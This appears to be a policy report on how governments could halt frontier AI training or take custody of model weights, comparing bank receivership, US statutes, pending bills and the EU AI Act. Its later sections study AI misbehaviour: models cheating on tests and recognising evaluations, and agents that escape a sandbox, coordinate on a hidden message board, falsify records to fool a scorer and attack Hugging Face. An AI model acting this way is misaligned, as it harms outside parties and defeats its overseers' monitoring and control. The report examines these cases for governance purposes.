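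If model weights have any legal protection, it is commonly as trade secrets, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. A leak while the receiver is selling them could therefore destroy much of their sale value.

A sale to a rival would also concentrate power in fewer companies. International rules sort the largest banks into five tiers by their importance to the financial system, with capital requirements rising at each tier. Regulators keep the top tier empty to deter banks from growing into it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests similar obligations for AI companies, scaled to their importance. Under such a rule, a government that sold one frontier developer to another would push the buyer towards the empty top tier.

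New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would avoid this kind of sale by turning failed AI providers into public research utilities, so that their technology is not sold cheaply to foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists. The proposal deals with developers that run out of money. A public utility that kept running a dangerous model would need to contain it as carefully as a private owner would.

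A receiver could also sell the company without the dangerous model. The FDIC already lets a buyer take over a failing bank's deposits without taking all of its assets, according to its page on *Transaction Types*, and it sold SVB this way. The receiver of an AI developer could likewise sell its data centre leases, customer contracts and older models, but keep the dangerous weights. This would raise less money, but it is the version of the bank remedy that best fits this case.

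### How weights lose their value

A frontier model earns most of its money in the months before a better one appears, whereas a mortgage held by a failed bank can pay interest for 30 years. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model, OpenAI earned about $2 billion after paying for the computing power to run its models. It had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. According to the paper, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months.

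That is about as long as the FDIC generally takes to resolve a bank. If a receiver worked at the same pace, the developer's best model could be nobody's first choice by the end. A long halt order would have a similar effect, because the developer would have to keep selling an ageing model while its rivals released new ones.

A model can remain dangerous after its commercial value has faded. One that can break into power grids keeps that ability until the grids' operators fix the weaknesses it exploits. The files can also outlast their commercial life. *Model weight preservation* describes Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models. A government might therefore have to guard weights that no company would pay much for.

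The government might also find that guarding the weights achieves less each month. Open and Chinese models trail those of the leading developers by only a few months, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). If one of those models gained the same dangerous ability as the seized model and anyone could download it, custody would only have delayed public access to that ability. The delay could still be valuable if grid operators used it to fix their systems.

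A buyer's earnings from the weights also depend on resources outside the files. Almost any lender can collect payments on a mortgage, but selling access to a frontier model requires thousands of chips, software to run it efficiently, and engineers who know how it behaves. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI assets often combine a company's own code and data with licensed components and outside infrastructure, so it is hard to say what a bankrupt developer owns. A receiver who acquired all the developer's rights would still need its suppliers to cooperate and its staff to stay.

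Model weights taken away from the developer's staff and data centres can lose most of their commercial value and remain almost as dangerous. A thief needs far fewer people and computers to misuse a single dangerous ability than a company needs to run the model as a business.

### What carries over from banking

Bank seizures are worth studying mainly because they show how a government can take control of a private company in hours and settle most of the arguments about money later. *The Resolutions Process*, a chapter of the FDIC's handbook, explains that speed is critical when a very large institution fails because the damage can reach the national economy. A government trying to secure model weights before someone finishes a 13-minute copy would have an even stronger need for powers that take effect immediately, as a bank receiver's do.

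Bank receivers also keep important services running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms should prepare for AI failures, warns that even a safe, well-documented AI system can become impossible to replace inside a service a firm must keep running. According to Tully, 11,900 businesses were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year.

It is debatable how badly a shutdown would hurt these customers. Schneier and Sanders regard the leading models as nearly interchangeable, which suggests that most customers could switch. But a hospital that has tested its software with one model would need time to test another. Like regulators who set up a bridge bank, officials could keep older, safer models available in the meantime, though they would need the chips and staff to do it.

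Putting a single official in charge would be especially useful at a company with an unusual structure. Under the plans in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. In 2008 the FHFA obtained the consent of two ordinary boards in a day, but officials seeking Anthropic's consent might first have to establish whose agreement counted. A conservator would avoid that problem by taking over the powers of the directors and all the shareholders.

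The same arrangement gives one person a great deal of power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a government could use safety powers to coerce developers into working with intelligence services or to punish those that fall out of favour. It proposes limits on data use, court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

A bank-style receiver would help most if a developer went bankrupt while holding a dangerous model. Ordinary bankruptcy aims to get creditors as much as possible for the company's assets, and the highest bidder might be foreign or careless. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, describes even ordinary AI companies' training data and weights as "legally radioactive". A receiver with a public duty could refuse the highest bid. The FDIC can already depart from the cheapest option when financial stability is at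 stake, and Congress could write a similar exception for public safety.

### Plans written before the crisis

After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large financial firms to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for how they could fail without harming the financial system (Zhang 2025, *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes similar plans for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous AI model. Such plans would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy included commitments to pause, but the company replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports in its 2026 rewrite.

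A useful developer's plan would list every place that holds a copy of the weights, the people who can access them, the customers who could not operate without the model, and the steps for securing the weights. The developer can compile this list far more easily in advance than officials can during a seizure.

When depositors panicked in March 2023, though, officials made little use of either living wills or the Act's special procedure for winding up large firms, according to Zhang (2026). One reason he gives is that Congress designed the system for trouble at a single institution, so it could not reassure people during a panic that threatened many. Officials could face the same problem with AI developers. If rivals are only months apart, a dangerous ability in one company's model may soon appear in several others, and a plan for taking over one company would not cover the rest.

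### Where the comparison fails

Bank regulators can seize a bank before it collapses because accountants can measure its capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues for bank-style rules but concedes that AI has no such measure. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' equity, so an auditor can check one figure against the others, but nobody can check a model's dangerous abilities this way. The paper acknowledges the objection that bank-style ratios might look rigorous and give false assurance, and responds by treating its measures as tools to be tested in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

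Even an AI developer's financial accounts can mislead. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz explains that the notes rose in value because the company did. A regulator who took the loss as a sign of distress would have misjudged the company's finances and learned nothing about its models.

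The paper names three other differences. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess a bank's risk and show their doubts in prices, but nothing similar tracks the danger of a developer's models. AI abilities can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors less time to think. And central banks can lend to the financial system when other safeguards fail, but no institution has a comparable way to reverse the spread of a harmful AI system. In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a former banker favours rules modelled on bank capital but also accepts that the harm from AI could be permanent and matter more than any financial loss.

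Supporters of bank-style oversight can answer part of this. Regulators oversee a bank as a whole and do not wait for a loan to go bad. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that AI rules should also address a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for giving supervisors wide access to information and room to use their judgement, on the grounds that no other form of regulation would work. Supervisors who already knew a company well could act on several kinds of evidence and would depend less on a single ratio.

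That answer is persuasive about the company, since a developer has directors, staff, contracts and customers much as a bank does. It does not help with the weights, because the FDIC's methods were never designed to contain files. Congress could borrow much of the law that lets a receiver take a company's place, but officials would learn more about guarding the weights from how governments handle nuclear material or seized cryptocurrency.

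## What legal powers exist and what bills would add

Congress has not written a receivership law for AI developers. To halt a training run or take custody of its checkpoints today, officials would have to use statutes written for military supply, foreign threats and exports. This section explains whether each of these laws, and each bill that would add to them, could be used to stop training, stop use of a model or transfer custody, and who would decide.

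### Supply, emergency and export laws

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders, and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities for defence. Officials might use the Act to claim a data centre's chips for defence work, interrupting a training run that was using them. But the developer could resume from its last checkpoint on other chips, and the government would have to argue that it needed the computing power, when its real concern was the model.

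The original Act also allowed the President to requisition property for defence, a power much closer to custody of model weights, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are temporary too. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so using them after that date depends on a later extension. A narrower seizure power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948. If a manufacturer refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, the President can take possession of its plant and run it. Congress aimed that power at companies that supply too little, not at developers racing to finish a dangerous model.

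Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can ban dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, or freeze the property. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. A freeze normally leaves the property where it is and forbids the holder to deal in it without a licence. The President can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack. He could use the Act to cut a developer off from foreign customers or investors. The Act is poorly suited to cases where the danger is an American company's own model, although officials could cite foreign spies trying to steal the weights as the threat from abroad.

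Export controls are the easiest of these powers to use quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. Its rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. However, export controls can only limit who has access to a technology. If officials applied one to a model in training, the developer's American staff could continue the work, although its foreign staff would have to stop.

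### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Programs called classifiers screened users' requests to Fable 5 and sent any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5.

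The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so Perez's account relies largely on Anthropic's statement and press reports. Officials cited national-security authorities and a demonstrated bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but did not disclose a specific finding about the threat. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

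The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Access resumed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez gives both sides some credit for reopening access step by step and on the basis of evidence, a process that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

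The directive shows that the government can get a model off the market within hours under existing law, or at least that a developer will comply before anybody tests the law in court. The shutdown was total partly because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A company that could might have kept serving Americans. The order left Anthropic's American staff free to use the model and train its successor, and the weights stayed where they were.

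Around the same time, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar arrangements by May 2026.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on frontier AI on 2 June, ten days before the directive. He had backed away from an expected order in May, and the version he signed lets developers choose to submit new models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory government licensing, preclearance or permits for developing new models. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break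 into computers.

Section 3(c) withholds a power but doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have under other laws, so the order neither supported nor blocked the June directive. The government has since gone beyond the order's voluntary reviews. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

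### Youngstown and the President's own powers

A President facing a dangerous model might order officials to seize the weights and defend the legality of the order later. President Truman did something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike and he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

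Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the President needed authority from either a statute or the Constitution, and had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, under which the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress has decided.

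Seizing model weights today would probably fall into the uncertain middle group. The government's best argument would be the emergency. Justice Clark, who voted against Truman, accepted that the President has broad authority in a grave national emergency, but thought he must follow any procedure Congress has set for it. Congress had set one for strikes but has set none for dangerous AI models, so a President who could show that an attack was days away would have a better case than Truman did. He would still be taking private property without a statute authorizing it, which is what the Court stopped in 1952.

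A law that gave officials some powers over AI and withheld others could leave the President with less room to act than he has now. At least one bill in Congress would do this explicitly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency.

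The bill covers a company if it runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It does not cover companies that run or offer such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would update the definitions every year. As written, the definitions leave out a company that has trained a dangerous model but not released anything, because it has no outside users or revenue. An established developer could also argue that the bill does not cover its next model until release.

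Companies within the bill would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures for use when there is credible evidence of a risk. A company might slow a model's responses, cut its computing power, switch off one of its abilities, or move services that depend on it to an earlier version.

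If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, he can order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so the test result in this report's power-grid example would not be enough for him to order a response.

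The four required actions all concern models in use, not training runs. A government lawyer could argue that an emergency order can also halt training, because it "may include" these actions, which leaves the list open. But a court would probably read that wording in light of the listed actions. The bill also doesn't require developers to be able to stop training, so an order to do so would lack the technical preparation that the bill requires for the other actions.

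A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government then verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. The company keeps the weights throughout. The duty to preserve the weights helps investigators and customers who hope to get the model back, but it also prevents the company from deleting a model that officials might later want destroyed. The bill does not specify how well the company must guard the weights.

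A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. The larger fine would hurt most businesses, but Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's figures. A developer convinced that it was weeks from a decisive lead might pay the fine rather than comply. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that asks the Secretary to reconsider an order must obey it in the meantime.

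### The FRONTIER Act

Another bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would allow a true halt order. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to committee as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the bill, but the July text is still the more detailed guide to how Congress might draft an emergency power.

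Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only a few ways the model could contribute, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading its developer's control.

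In the power-grid example, the Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, he would have to give the developer a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would bind the developer on delivery and last up to 45 days. To keep the run stopped for longer, he would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and he could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

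Bank law also requires officials to give fresh written reasons every 90 days, but missing the deadline has the opposite effect. When a bank falls below the critical capital line, the regulator must move towards seizing it unless the decision to wait is renewed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must let the developer resume if the halt is not renewed. The Act's default protects the developer from an order that officials have not reconsidered, but it leaves the public exposed if they are slow or distracted.

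Under the bill, an order would normally cover any version made by altering the model's weights, including by further training or by merging it with another model. It would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the first model's outputs. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of it and helped the developer get around it. A data-centre owner who knowingly kept the run going would also be violating the order.

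The definition of a frontier model could complicate a halt. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer might argue that a half-trained model does not yet qualify. But "development" probably includes a run that is still below the threshold, since the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model.

The penalties are stiffer than those in Lieu's bill in that anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs somebody else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. That may deter executives more than a fine would. The maximum civil fine is lower, at $10 million per violation per day.

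Section 8 does not give the government custody of model weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from the storage of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could still influence how weights are stored, because an order can depend on whether particular security measures are in place. For example, he could forbid all internal use until the developer moved the weights to a better-guarded system. The developer would still hold the files and could leave them where they were if it was willing to stop using the model.

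The bill would also make section 8 the only means by which any federal official, expressly including the President, may limit a developer's work on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Taking the weights would plainly limit that work. A President who seized them on this ground after the bill became law would be acting against a decision of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. The clause would probably also apply to a repeat of the June directive if officials justified it by the same kind of risk. They might try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

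The July text would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, and a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

### The bills of late 2026

Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state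 laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, after evaluation by independent verifiers. This would reverse the burden of the June directive, because the model would stay off the market until the government approved its release. But a developer waiting for approval would still have the finished weights, and the licensing requirement would not by itself prevent the next training run. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

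The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training itself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs could presumably cover computing power, and a developer that reached such a limit would have to stop its training run even if no one had declared an emergency.

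The sponsors also promise emergency powers, which Representative Sara Jacobs described as a "targeted emergency authority" to halt models that pose a grave and urgent threat (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would not have the embedded evaluators who are supposed to know when to do so.

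These bills are far from becoming law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, and its text is still open for comment. An older bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

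The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that went further than any of these. Its emergency powers would have let officials halt frontier development and seize or sequester model weights.

Existing state AI laws mostly require reports, assessments or disclosures. Perez finds that they do not give officials the power to interrupt a running system. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

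### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power over general-purpose models that American regulators lack. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand technical access to a model to evaluate it, but it cannot take the weights away.

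The Commission's power to act before a model reaches the market is less clear. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before release. Read broadly, this prevents the Commission from intervening in a training run or anything else that happens inside the laboratory, however dangerous the model. The Act's reporting rule supports a narrower reading. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may well learn this before training ends. Requiring this notice would be odd if the Commission could not act on it. Still, the reporting duty is only weak support for a power to stop a training run.

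The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it can be hard to tell which tests those are, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During an internal test of cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could call this research that went wrong, and Hugging Face could reply that the agents had attacked a real company. Much the same argument would arise in the United States under the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents during structured testing but defines red-teaming, a common kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

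### What is still missing

The table compares the main powers. Its first three rows cover existing US law, the next four cover bills or drafts, and the last covers EU law.

| Power | Can it stop training? | Can it stop use? | Can it transfer custody? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Only by diverting chips to defence work | Only in the same way | No; the requisition power lapsed in 1953 | President |
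| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only through a foreign interest | Dealings with foreigners | No, apart from some foreign property during hostilities | President |
| Export controls | No, but they can exclude foreign staff | Use by foreigners, and in June 2026 everyone's | No | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not among the listed actions | Yes | No; the company must preserve the weights | Homeland Security Secretary |
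| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Yes, including internal use | No, and it restricts other routes | Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through emergency orders or growth limits | Yes | Not among its reported powers | Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
| MONITOR Act | Its licence concerns release | Yes, by refusing approval | Not among its reported powers | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
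| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Disputed before release | Yes | No | European Commission |

Other countries have not gone much further. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. Korea's law on information services provides for an "emergency shutdown", and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. None of the forty fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may run again. The two July bills in Congress would each address part of this, as Lieu's would require companies to preserve the weights and the FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the conditions for lifting it.

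Perez would add a duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, and an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The emergency power matters most for training runs because a cloud company or data-centre owner can cut off the chips even if the developer refuses to cooperate. Most of the bills address the developer first.

More legal authority would not be enough in every case. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, those who could have stopped it mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to act, while for physical harms and AI agents they mostly lacked the technical means.

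## What evidence would justify the last step, and whether officials would act on it

Bank regulators want to limit the risk that a bank will fail, but Tarullo points out that nobody can measure that risk directly, so they measure things like capital and liquidity. A regulator who closes a bank because its capital ratio is too low is relying on one of these indirect measures. Officials considering custody of model weights would need indirect measures too, and they would have far less experience of how often those measures are wrong. They would also have to judge both how dangerous the model is and whether they can leave it with the developer.

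### What could serve as a trigger

Capability tests give the earliest warning, because staff can run them on a checkpoint before training ends. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a power grid's control software, it is hard to argue that it lacks the ability. But a model can also pass a test by cheating, for instance by finding the answer key, and get credit for a skill it lacks. Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating attempted it. Afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder, which adds that the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. Low scores can also mislead, because some tests contain tasks that nobody can solve.

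Incidents show what a model does when the consequences are real, but they come late, and the number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly someone searches. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and reported three break-ins to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a batch of records containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

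Rates from such incidents are also hard to apply to ordinary use. When AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have.

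A failed safeguard is easier for outsiders to check, because they can repeat the bypass. The Commerce Department relied on such a failure for its June 2026 directive. A bypass is a better reason to withdraw a model than to seize it, since filters on users' requests don't stop a thief who has the model's weights.

Once officials can confirm that a model's weights have been stolen, taking custody of them is too late for that model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond. A more useful trigger would be a failed theft attempt, or an inspection showing that the developer could not have detected a successful one.

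A developer's refusal to comply with an order is the easiest signal to prove in court, but it is weak evidence about the model, because a company may refuse a mistaken order in good faith. Refusal combined with a strong test result makes the best case for custody, since every milder measure depends on the developer obeying.

Neither developers nor governments appear to have published how often any of these signals would lead officials to seize a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

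### When a model suspects a test

An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it would sabotage safety research given the chance. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. Testers can hardly find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, because they would need to compare runs where the model suspected a test with runs where it did not. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about four in every hundred are left for that comparison. AISI itself has warned that models which recognise a test may change their behaviour, making the results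 less reliable.

Anthropic looked for the same problem using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, its investigators found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

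Officials learn much less from a behaviour test if dangerous models can recognise it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags nine of those 10 along with 50 of the 990 safe ones. A flagged model then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous (9 out of 59), and a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance. Now suppose the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it flags only one of them. A model that passes then has nearly a 1% chance of being dangerous, about the same as officials would have assumed without any test. A flag is still some evidence of danger, but a flagged model's chance of being dangerous falls to about 2%.

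Bad behaviour in a test therefore keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. A developer might answer that the model attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse after the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

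Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings and warns that without it, governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims. Until evaluators have that access, officials would do better to rely on what a model has demonstrably done than on a clean record in alignment evaluations. A clean record would also be a weak reason to lift a halt.

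### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it never planned to release. On 12 May, during one of these runs, an agent left a note on a server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent tricked the same server into connecting it to the open internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

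On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the server as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test in progress did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

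The test was ExploitGym, in which models try to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, and the attack could not have improved their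 scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, 22 days after the June alert.

### Was it a covered incident?

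The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order only after a covered incident. The table compares the U.S. House text of the bill with the facts. The first three rows concern whether the bill covers the company and its model. The next four list kinds of incident, any one of which would be enough, and the last row applies to all four.

| What the bill asks | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
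| Did developing the system take over $100 million of computing power? | OpenAI calls the main model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no cost | Probably |
| Does the company offer the system to others? | It sells GPT-5.6 Sol but never offered the main model | Not for the main model |
| Did the system earn $500 million in the previous calendar year? | GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025 | Unclear |
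| Did it sabotage a shutdown instruction? | OpenAI's accounts mention no such sabotage | Probably not |
| Did it cause ten deaths or $100 million of damage? | OpenAI's accounts mention no deaths and give no damage figure | Probably not |
| Did it hide its actions from a monitoring mechanism? | Agents falsified small parts of some records to fool the scorer | Unclear |
| Did it pursue a goal its developer did not intend? | Agents attacked another company to learn about a test | Yes |
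| Did this happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing"? | The attack began in a test and reached real systems | Unclear |

The revenue question depends on what counts as the system. If it is a single model, the bill would not cover most new models in their first year, when they are likely to be at the frontier. If it is ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI easily qualifies, but the main model in this attack was not part of ChatGPT.

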